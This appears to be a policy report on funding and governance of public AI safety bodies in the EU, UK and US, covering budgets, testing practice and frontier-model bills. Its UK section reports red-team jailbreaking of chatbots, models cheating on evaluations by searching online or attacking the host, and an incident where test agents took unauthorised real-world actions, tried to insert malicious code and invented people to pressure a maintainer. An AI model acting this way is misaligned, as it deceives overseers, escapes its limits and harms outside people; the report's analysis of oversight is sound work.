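Brundage argues that a project with a large lead could take its time over safety and bring together experts who now work for competing companies. Brundage gives no budget, but the project would eventually need much of the leading companies' computing power, which would make it closer in size to the AI industry than to CERN. Governments might not have to buy all of that hardware again, but they would have to persuade its owners to share control, which may be harder than raising €30 billion.

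Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has proposed something similar. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* describes a joint scientific project that would centralise the training of frontier models, and an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### Would it make AI safer?

A new laboratory with public backing could add to the pressure to race that Gan modelled, especially if politicians judged it by how quickly it caught up with other AI developers. Its discoveries could also help those developers build more capable models.

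CFG answers that Europe should explore different methods from American companies instead of trying to beat them at theirs. The laboratory might then find a safer way to build AI and set a standard for others. But Petropoulos and colleagues also want the laboratory to be able to advance the most capable AI systems in the world one day, and the more it pursues that aim, the weaker this answer becomes. A rule against training frontier models would remove much of the danger, but also one of the plan's main attractions for governments.

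Brundage's version avoids this problem only if the leading developers join. If two or three stay out, the merged project becomes another competitor, possibly a very strong one. He suggests that companies might join to avoid harsher regulation, and countries to gain access to advanced AI and a say in its use. He concedes that the idea lacks a detailed plan and that countries such as the United States and China trust each other very little. A merger would also concentrate power, so he proposes keeping the technology in one project but spreading control over it, for example by requiring wide approval for dangerous steps.

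Recruiting staff would be difficult too. The planned budget of €500,000 per employee is high for a public body, but Juijn and colleagues note that Google DeepMind has offered top researchers millions of dollars in shares. They expect large amounts of computing power to attract scientists who can't get it at universities. That seems plausible, though the attraction would fade as companies' data centres grew. Chatham House adds that researchers might not want to work where they can't use the most capable models. They might also do better safety work inside the companies, close to the people building those models.

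The record of similar EU bodies is mixed. Petropoulos and colleagues note that EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs the EU's shared supercomputers, started work only ten months after the Commission proposed it. But by the end of 2023 it had just 36 staff, and it blamed its hiring problems on a small administrative team and a shortage of specialists. CFG's laboratory would need 3,000 people. Petropoulos and colleagues think it could do better by avoiding the restrictive hiring rules that EuroHPC adopted voluntarily.

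Large scientific projects also often run late and over budget. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers spent a decade designing and building CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Chatham House points out that data centres should be quicker to build because builders can add standard chips and servers in stages. But the EU announced its gigafactory plan in February 2025 and doesn't expect construction to begin until 2027. Sites must start operating within 18 months of contract signing, so some may not open until 2029, and AI could change a great deal before then.

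A more basic objection is that safety is held back by a lack of political will and enforcement rather than a lack of research. Companies already know about some dangerous practices, and another laboratory can't make them stop. A European laboratory would probably remain well behind the leading companies, and a merger that included them all is unlikely. On this view, governments should first agree on binding limits and then create an authority to check compliance. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, developed in a similar way, with countries strengthening its controls after the first agreement.

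This argument is strongest where effective precautions exist but companies don't use them. It is weaker where nobody knows what would work, because a law that requires a company to keep control of a highly capable model doesn't provide a method for doing so. Enforcement also depends on technology, and the hardware research in CFG's plan includes tools for verifying how people use AI chips. But if dangerous models are only a year or two away, a laboratory that takes three years to build will come too late, and limits that governments can impose now matter more.

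Elliot Jones's assessment for Chatham House, in Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (2024), supports the idea only in part. A CERN for AI could make useful technical contributions and offer an alternative to research controlled by companies. Its intergovernmental status might protect it from political pressure. But technical research would cover only some of AI's risks, because others depend on how people use a system. Companies could also gain influence over a laboratory that relied on them for information, and they might fear that giving it access would expose their models to theft. Chatham House warns that the laboratory could prove too expensive, too cumbersome or unnecessary, and that it couldn't replace regulation.

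A smaller safety laboratory therefore seems better justified than CFG's full plan. It would cost far less and add less to competition, but it would need guaranteed access to the most capable models, which neither CFG's budget nor its governance design provides.

### What the EU has funded so far

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in February 2025 that Europe wanted to repeat CERN's success. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*, a Commission spokeswoman later called the comparison symbolic. The EU has since started several projects that resemble parts of CFG's plan, but none combines a large research staff and concentrated computing power with a main focus on safety.

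RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, comes closest in name to the European AI research council that von der Leyen had promised. The Commission launched a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million from its research programme. *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, had called for an independent institution with its own researchers and priority access to public computing power. RAISE has so far taken a looser form. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* describes three online platforms and a scheme for companies and foundations to pledge support. Nvidia, Google DeepMind and Mistral are among the first to take part. Participants can contribute computing time, software, data and training as well as money. The main purpose is to help scientists use AI.

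*The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion article in Science|Business, accuses the Commission of using CERN's name for initiatives that fall far short of CERN. It calls on a coalition of countries to build a real pan-European research centre.

Shared computing has received much more money. The EU has 19 AI Factories, and its July 2026 call offers up to €10 billion of EU and national funding for gigafactories. The Commission hopes for at least €20 billion more from private investors. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* lists the maximum EU contributions:

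| Type of site | Number of sites | First phase, € million each | Second phase, € million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | up to 4 | 100 | 400 |
| Larger | up to 3 | 200 | 800 |

If all seven sites go ahead, the EU will pay up to €5 billion, and national governments must match it. Only €1 billion of the EU's share belongs to the first phase. Stan (2026) also reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that only about €1 billion has been committed, so most of the hoped-for €30 billion is not yet secured. The call closed on 12 November, and the Commission expects to choose the winners by early 2027.

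If the private money arrives, the gigafactories could have more chips than CFG proposed for its laboratory. But they will serve businesses, universities and public authorities, and the call doesn't reserve a share for safety research. The public funding will buy computing time, which the EU and national governments could give to safety researchers. That would be a much cheaper way to start a safety laboratory than building new data centres.

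The EU has already used its supercomputers to support a large model. In June 2026, a group led by the Italian company Domyn won an EU competition to build an open model covering all 24 official EU languages (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). The prize was up to 2.5 percent of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year (Key4biz, *AI, la strategia Ue per creare un ecosistema digitale “Made in Europa”*). The competition aimed to strengthen European AI rather than to make AI safer.

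On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit laboratory with the Commission's support. It will hire its own researchers and choose its own projects, much as CFG proposed. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* puts the resources for its first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help.

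The seven countries are also considering giving EFAI 100 million hours of chip time a year. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, or less than 3 percent of the number in CFG's plan. The announced research themes include models of the physical world, new learning methods and tools for science. Better learning methods might make AI more reliable, but safety isn't one of the stated priorities.

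The European AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the EU's rules for the most capable models. It began with a budget of about €46.5 million and had more than 125 staff in 2025, some of whom promote AI rather than regulate it. Petropoulos and colleagues reported that the Office had struggled to attract technical experts and a lead scientific adviser. CFG's laboratory would have 24 times as many staff, and its budget for a single year would be more than 200 times the Office's starting budget. Anyone who thinks enforcement is the main weakness could favour expanding the Office, which would cost far less than building the laboratory.

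## The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI developers' models, usually before their release, and reports its findings to the companies and the government. It doesn't build frontier models itself. Its planned budget of £60 million a year is less than 1 percent of what CFG's laboratory would cost, yet Mint describes it as the best-funded agency of its kind in the world.

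### Origin, staff and computing power

The idea for the institute came out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalls that the speed of progress had surprised even the company heads. The government first created a Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November.

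In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute was then part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and leave out bias and freedom of speech. The minister responsible said its work wouldn't change. The narrow remit makes budgets easier to compare, because nearly all of the institute's money counts as safety spending in the strict sense.

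The institute had more than 100 technical staff by March 2026. Ordinary civil service salaries are too low to compete for them, so it adds a "technical allowance". AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice, offers between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top grade, the allowance nearly doubles a base salary of £74,605, and the employer's pension contribution adds about £21,600. The New York Times reports that many staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

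If 100 technical staff all earned the maximum, their pay and pensions would cost less than £17 million a year, little more than a quarter of the budget. This suggests that the pay ceiling limits recruitment more than the budget does, so extra money would buy less expertise than it would if the institute could pay more.

Reorganisation is another threat to staffing. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. According to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, has warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random.

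The institute gets its computing power from machines that the government has bought for researchers in general. AISI's *About* page lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public compute. That is 25 times the institute's annual budget, but it is the value of the shared machines, not of the institute's time on them.

### Reconciling the budget figures

In October 2025, DSIT (2025) published a spending plan that gave the institute £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, ending in March 2030. The £240 million that press reports give for 2025 is the total for those four years, and the annual budget they put at about £66 million is the one for 2025/26.

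The plan therefore cut the budget by 9 percent in April 2026, before adjusting for inflation. DSIT said the money would maintain current operations, but warned that its actual spending might differ from these figures.

In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute but did not say over what period. If the institute receives it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year. The same Budget included £40 million for a separate National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents.

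The New York Times reported a total of £360 million in May. That happens to equal £240 million plus £120 million, but the Treasury didn't announce the £120 million until five months later. The newspaper's figure probably includes money from earlier years.

Comparisons with the US centre vary because writers choose different years for Britain and different totals for the United States. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the institute's funding at almost six times the US centre's, counting the centre's ordinary budget of $10 million plus $5 million, half of a two-year loan. The ratios in the table use an exchange rate of £1 to $1.34, which is implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

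| UK budget | Ratio to $10 million | Ratio to $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/26: £66 million ($88 million) | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| 2026/27: £60 million ($80 million) | 8.0 | 5.4 |

For the current year, the most complete comparison is 5.4 to 1.

### How it tests a model before release

The institute relies on developers to provide their models, which they do before release under voluntary agreements. Companies may also let it switch off their classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so that testers can see what the model can do without them. The institute says it also has privileged access to companies' development methods, but The New York Times reports that its researchers aren't told how the leading models are trained. This makes it easier for them to measure what a model does than to explain why.

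Specialist teams then test the model in areas such as cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the manipulation of people, and escape from human control. In a cyber test, an AI agent may have to find protected data in a simulated computer network, called a "cyber range", without human help. One range requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. The institute gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run many of its tests, so other testers don't have to build their own.

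Another team attacks models' safeguards to find out how hard it would be for a criminal to make a model do the harm that capability tests show is possible. The New York Times watched four testers ask a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. The team took about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. Some team members look for signs that a model is deceiving its users or sabotaging research, and others try to defeat the controls meant to contain such a model.

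The institute's testers report the faults they find to the company, which tries to fix them and tells the testers what it has done. The company still decides whether to release the model. The testers also brief British officials and allied governments, and the institute publishes some of its results. In April 2026 it published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model, and the UK government used them in an open letter warning business leaders about cyberattacks.

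### What the tests have found

DSIT (2026) reported in July that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of this work. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models' success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 percent in 2023 to around 50 percent in 2025, and the length of some cyber tasks they could complete alone was doubling about every eight months. By April 2026, the institute estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every four months, a rate that would mean eightfold growth in a year instead of nearly threefold.

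Safeguards also improved. Testers took minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in the next, about 40 times as long. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. A delay of several hours may discourage an amateur but would hardly stop a well-organised group.

Dangerous abilities also spread to models that anyone can download. AISI found that two recent open models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the recent gap holds, testing a closed model before release gives defenders roughly half a year to prepare before similar abilities are freely available.

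A high test score may overstate a model's skill unless somebody checks how the model earned it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes a July 2026 study in which five OpenAI and Anthropic models had to find hidden strings of text in simulated systems. All five sometimes broke the rules, for instance by searching for answers online or attacking the computer that hosted the test. Rates ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, or 67 runs out of 475. These are minimum rates because the automated monitor may have missed some cases. When asked about their behaviour, the models described it as wrong less than half of the time.

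A far more serious case came to light on 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had run one cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, partly to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

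Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 must account for the other nine runs, about a fifth of its 43. This isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model would misbehave, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task seem impossible within the rules. But agents sometimes went beyond the rules even with correct instructions, so the prompt explains only part of what happened.

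The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed. The institute had no system to watch the agents as they worked. Its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, and staff stopped the tests within an hour. The incident is a good reason to treat secure test sites as infrastructure in their own right, since a testing body without them can endanger the public.

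The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened internet access and added live monitoring. It announced on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), that most testing could resume. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the pause. The institute had tested the model before release, but its most dangerous cyber tests were on hold at the time.

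Some outside evidence suggests that the institute's work is useful to developers. Companies often release a model with a system card, which describes its abilities and how it was tested. Transformer reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both credit the institute with finding several vulnerabilities. Neither card credits the US centre with finding any. Companies choose what to include in these cards, so the cards are weak evidence about problems the institute found that weren't fixed, but they do show that its testers found faults the developers considered worth acknowledging.

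By RAND's break-even method, the institute's annual budget of about $80 million would pay for itself if its work prevented eight deaths a year, with a statistical life valued at $10 million, or a single $80 million cyberattack. That seems a modest target for a body that finds weaknesses in models with hundreds of millions of users, provided that companies fix faults they would otherwise have missed.

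### The Alignment Project

The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their developers and users intend. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reported in February 2026 that the fund had more than £27 million available. The first round funded 60 projects in eight countries. Researchers can also receive computing time and advice from the institute's scientists.

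If the first round used the whole £27 million fund, the average grant was about £450,000. The average was smaller if some of the money was meant for the second round, which DSIT planned to open in summer 2026. The £27 million is money available rather than money paid out. Some of it comes from public bodies, so adding it to the institute's budget could count some money twice.

OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, philanthropic funds, and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. Some companies whose models the institute tests are therefore funding research it manages.

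This gives OpenAI little direct leverage over testing, because the grants go to outside researchers and the government pays the testers' salaries. But applicants may avoid subjects that would embarrass a donor, and the institute may hesitate to criticise a company whose next contribution it is counting on. To avoid a conflict of interest, Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his shares after joining the institute. The institute can't cut its ties to the companies as completely, because it also needs their models. A compulsory levy on developers could raise the same money, and they wouldn't be free to withdraw it.

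### Institutes in other countries

Canada, Japan, Korea and Singapore have government AI safety institutes that are smaller than the British one. Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year, roughly a tenth of the British institute's annual funding. Singapore built its institute on the Digital Trust Centre, a university laboratory that it had launched in 2022 with S$50 million. Japan and Korea placed theirs inside larger public agencies, so their costs are harder to identify separately.

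These institutes can share methods and divide the work. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a record of a parliamentary debate, describes an international network that includes Canada, Singapore, Australia, Kenya, the United States and the EU. Britain has coordinated it since December 2025. But bigger budgets wouldn't guarantee the smaller institutes access to the newest models. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States allowed to test it.

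### Dependence on goodwill

That privileged access is not guaranteed. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic left the institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

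Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a senior US official as saying that this policy applied to every new frontier model. In October, The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that access would continue but acknowledged that a country relying on foreign technology can't treat any arrangement as permanent. The institute's access therefore depends on the goodwill of the US government as well as the companies.

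The institute has no legal power to demand access to a model or block a release. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it would get statutory powers, the minister promised none and said existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them. The institute hasn't asked for such powers either. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to help the industry develop standards, not impose requirements.

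Under a voluntary system, a company that trusts the testers may give them unfiltered models and help them interpret the results, whereas one compelled to cooperate may provide only what the law requires. The institute can also begin work without waiting for legislation. But cooperation is least certain when a test could delay a profitable release, which is when the public most needs an independent result.

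Parliament could make testing a condition of selling frontier models in Britain. That would stop a company from withdrawing from testing after a bad result while continuing to sell there. It wouldn't have settled the dispute over Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic hadn't made that model available in Britain. The condition would also be hard to apply to models that companies use only inside their American offices. A power to block releases would require agreed risk thresholds, so that developers know in advance what counts as failure.

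The institute keeps much of its research private, which is understandable when the subject is biological weapons or software flaws. But Parliament can't judge how well the institute is doing without some access to its staff and findings. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to MPs who wanted to meet it, and had then proposed a date when they would be away.

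The government is giving the institute a larger role. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says the institute will publish proposed international standards for discussion by the G20 and offer its expertise to other countries. Burnham wants independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks. The institute told him in a letter in late November that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. More testing could show when those techniques fail, but the institute would still have to persuade the developer, and perhaps the US government, to act on the result.

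## The US federal AI testing centre and the bills to expand it

The British institute's American counterpart is a small centre in the Commerce Department. It has less money, fewer people and less influence than the British institute, although its job should be easier because most of the leading AI companies are in the United States.

The Biden administration founded the federal AI testing centre as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. Congress has never passed a law establishing the centre, so an administration can rename,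 redirect or close it at will.

### A small budget and no permanent director

Congress gave the centre $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The loan from a federal technology fund, counted in the comparison with Britain, added $5 million for 2026. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) still put the allocation at $10 million a year on 8 November, after fiscal 2027 had begun on 1 October.

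The British institute has more than three times as many staff as the US centre, Transformer reports. If an employee costs $300,000 a year in pay, benefits and office space, $10 million supports 33 people and leaves nothing for computing. The centre has still attracted some of the strongest technical staff in Washington. Its head of AI safety in mid-2026 was Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models.

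The centre has struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns four days after he took over. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer links the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards that company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has since also been its acting director.

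The centre's work also became less public. In May the Commerce Department deleted the section of its website describing testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press in the autumn that the administration wanted the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

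### Why its tests had little influence

In June 2026 the government blocked a frontier model, and the centre played a small part in the decision. On 2 June Trump signed an order stating that it created no mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, considers the controls part of a de facto licensing system. Anthropic had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

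The centre seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and government officials. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest among people close to the president, including the Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff, a former AI adviser and several business leaders. The centre had just as little influence when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

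This account relies partly on unnamed sources, and a private briefing can change a decision without leaving a public record. There are still good reasons to believe it. Companies give the centre their models voluntarily, and no law obliges the companies or officials outside the centre to act on its findings. Nobody had agreed on a risk threshold beforehand, so officials had no set response to a worrying test result. The president's advisers could weigh the result against trade, politics and their opinion of the company.

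A larger budget alone wouldn't change this. The British institute has no legal powers either, but it has better connections inside government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser in mid-2026, and the institute works closely with the national cybersecurity agency.

The centre's purpose has become less clear. In September the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that provides for internal and external auditors, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked Associated Press what was left for government testers to do.

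### What Congress has proposed to pay

A law can authorise a budget, but the centre receives nothing until Congress also appropriates the money. The proposals to expand the centre have mostly concerned authorisation.

The largest proposal came in early June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft proposed giving the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office. It also proposed putting the centre in charge of licensing private organisations to check AI developers.

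Obernolte's narrower bill, H.R. 9363, would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Obernolte called the $20 million insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. The committee's chairman and its senior Democrat also favoured more money.

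The $20 million figure comes from a procedural limit rather than an estimate of the work. House rules stop a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which was $20 million, according to Transformer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects this sum would let the centre do roughly what it does now, "but maybe a little bit better".

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science and technology official, told the same committee that the centre could use more resources. OpenAI had disclosed the day before that one of its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. FedScoop reports that Kratsios stressed how hard it is to compete with industry pay. He wants experts to join the government for "tours of duty". More funding will help the centre recruit only if it can offer better pay and enough posts. H.R. 9363 limits the number of "critical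 technical experts" the centre may hire, and Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove that limit.

### Federal research money

Testers also need new methods, since nobody yet knows how to measure some of the dangers. On the day it approved H.R. 9363, the committee voted 29 to 0 to put the National AI Research Resource into law. The resource is a shared pool of computing power, data and tools for researchers who can't afford their own. According to Roll Call, Obernolte told the committee that without it, advanced research might happen only in private at large companies.

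In January 2023, a federal task force proposed $2.6 billion over six years for the National AI Research Resource, or about $430 million a year. The resource began as a pilot in 2024, using computing time and services contributed by federal agencies and companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which runs it, asked for $30 million for the pilot in its 2025 budget request, about 7 percent of the proposed yearly amount. The resource serves all kinds of AI research, so only part of any increase would go to safety.

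NSF says it spends more than $700 million a year on AI research. In October 2023 it announced $10.9 million in grants, partly funded by philanthropy, for research on safe AI systems. Even if researchers had spent all of the grant money within a year, it would have been about 1.6 percent of NSF's AI spending. The share for trustworthy AI, a broader category, is certainly higher.

The federal government is willing to spend far more on using AI than on testing it. The Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up scientific research with AI in fields such as energy and materials, has a headline figure of $5 billion. That is 500 times the centre's yearly budget and half the cost of the safety programme that RAND assessed. Some of the mission's computers could also run safety experiments, though that is not its purpose.

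### Three bills on frontier models

By early December 2026, members of Congress had drafted three bills that would give a Commerce Department regulator real authority over frontier models. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan outlined a tougher version in November without Obernolte's formal support. Targeted News Service reported that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and that Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

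Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* and judge SAFE the strongest. The table shows the main differences.

| | SAFE | MONITOR | FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Control over release | Commerce Secretary can block a model | Developer needs approval before release | Commerce Secretary can issue emergency orders |
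| Federal safety standards | Binding | Part of the licensing system | None that bind |
| Republican sponsor | Maloy | None | None on the revised version |

Under SAFE, government staff would test a model before a company used it internally and again before its release. The earlier test matters because a company may use its most capable model for months before selling it. SAFE would also let the centre limit how quickly a developer's models improve, or require people to oversee the work. Hashim and colleagues think the centre could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. SAFE would make developers liable for unintended harm their models did to outsiders.

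MONITOR would turn the administration's improvised approvals into a formal licence. The government would still rely on private organisations for the tests, so the quality of its decisions would be limited by the quality of their work.

FRONTIER leaves more to the companies. In the July version, large developers must publish a safety framework and have a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Very large ones must also hire a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework is good enough. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the opinion newsletter amuse on X, gives the cut-off for this group as more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each company still writes its own rules, and without a binding federal standard, two verifiers could judge the same danger differently.

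Private testing may save the government less than it appears to, because officials still need the expertise to license testers and notice poor work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with only about five frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. It also warns that a rule requiring tests before release will work only to the extent that the centre has the staff and tools to keep up. One critical essay on the July bill is titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Hashim and colleagues compare the bills' powers but give no budget for any of them.

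Timing is SAFE's main weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months, which would be July 2028 if Trump signed the bill in January 2027. FRONTIER's July version gave officials 180 days to write the main rules, including those for licensing verifiers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The verifiers would then need time to obtain licences and hire staff.

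A signature in January is unlikely in any case. Trump has resisted anything he thinks would hold the industry back. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Democrats will control both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would still need four Republican senators to end a filibuster and eleven to override a veto.

State law therefore matters in the meantime. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*. The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from adding requirements on audits and incident reports, but all three bills now leave stronger state laws in place.

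### Reporting accidents

FRONTIER has the most fully described system for reporting accidents. In the July version, a developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to a new under secretary for AI security:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or steals them
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model
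- a model deceives its developer to get round its controls, outside a designed test, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the deadline as 72 hours. Trahan's November revision would widen the reporting duty further.

The definition covers some events in which nobody is hurt. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that state laws require actual harm for some incidents where the June draft did not. Near misses are worth reporting because they are much more common than disasters and often have the same causes. The July bill also added deception, which the June draft had left out.

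The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill, would give companies 15 days to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Its wording might not require companies to report the accident that prompted the bill, the attack on Hugging Face. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside "structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

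*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) says SAFE would also require incident reports, and its sponsors promise civil penalties for violations. If Congress passed several of these bills, a company might have to report the same accident to Commerce, Homeland Security and several states, each with its own deadline and definition. A single form would save work, but a centre that can't publish its findings would still struggle to tell other developers what went wrong.

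### The cost of testers in five companies

The announcement of the SAFE outline gives no budget for embedded evaluators. The table gives rough estimates for three sizes of programme, assuming five companies. The cost depends mainly on how many evaluators each company needs.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators in each company | 6 | 12 | 25 |
| Evaluators in all five | 30 | 60 | 125 |
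| Central staff | 20 | 40 | 75 |
| Yearly cost per employee | $300,000 | $350,000 | $500,000 |
| Total staff cost | $15 million | $35 million | $100 million |
| Computing for tests | $10 million | $25 million | $50 million |
| Total per year | $25 million | $60 million | $150 million |

The medium programme would put three specialists in each company for each of four subjects: cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, loss of control, and the company's own security. The central staff would write the tests, set standards and investigate incidents. The cost per employee includes benefits, offices and security clearances. Ordinary federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, so the large programme assumes Congress would allow special pay.

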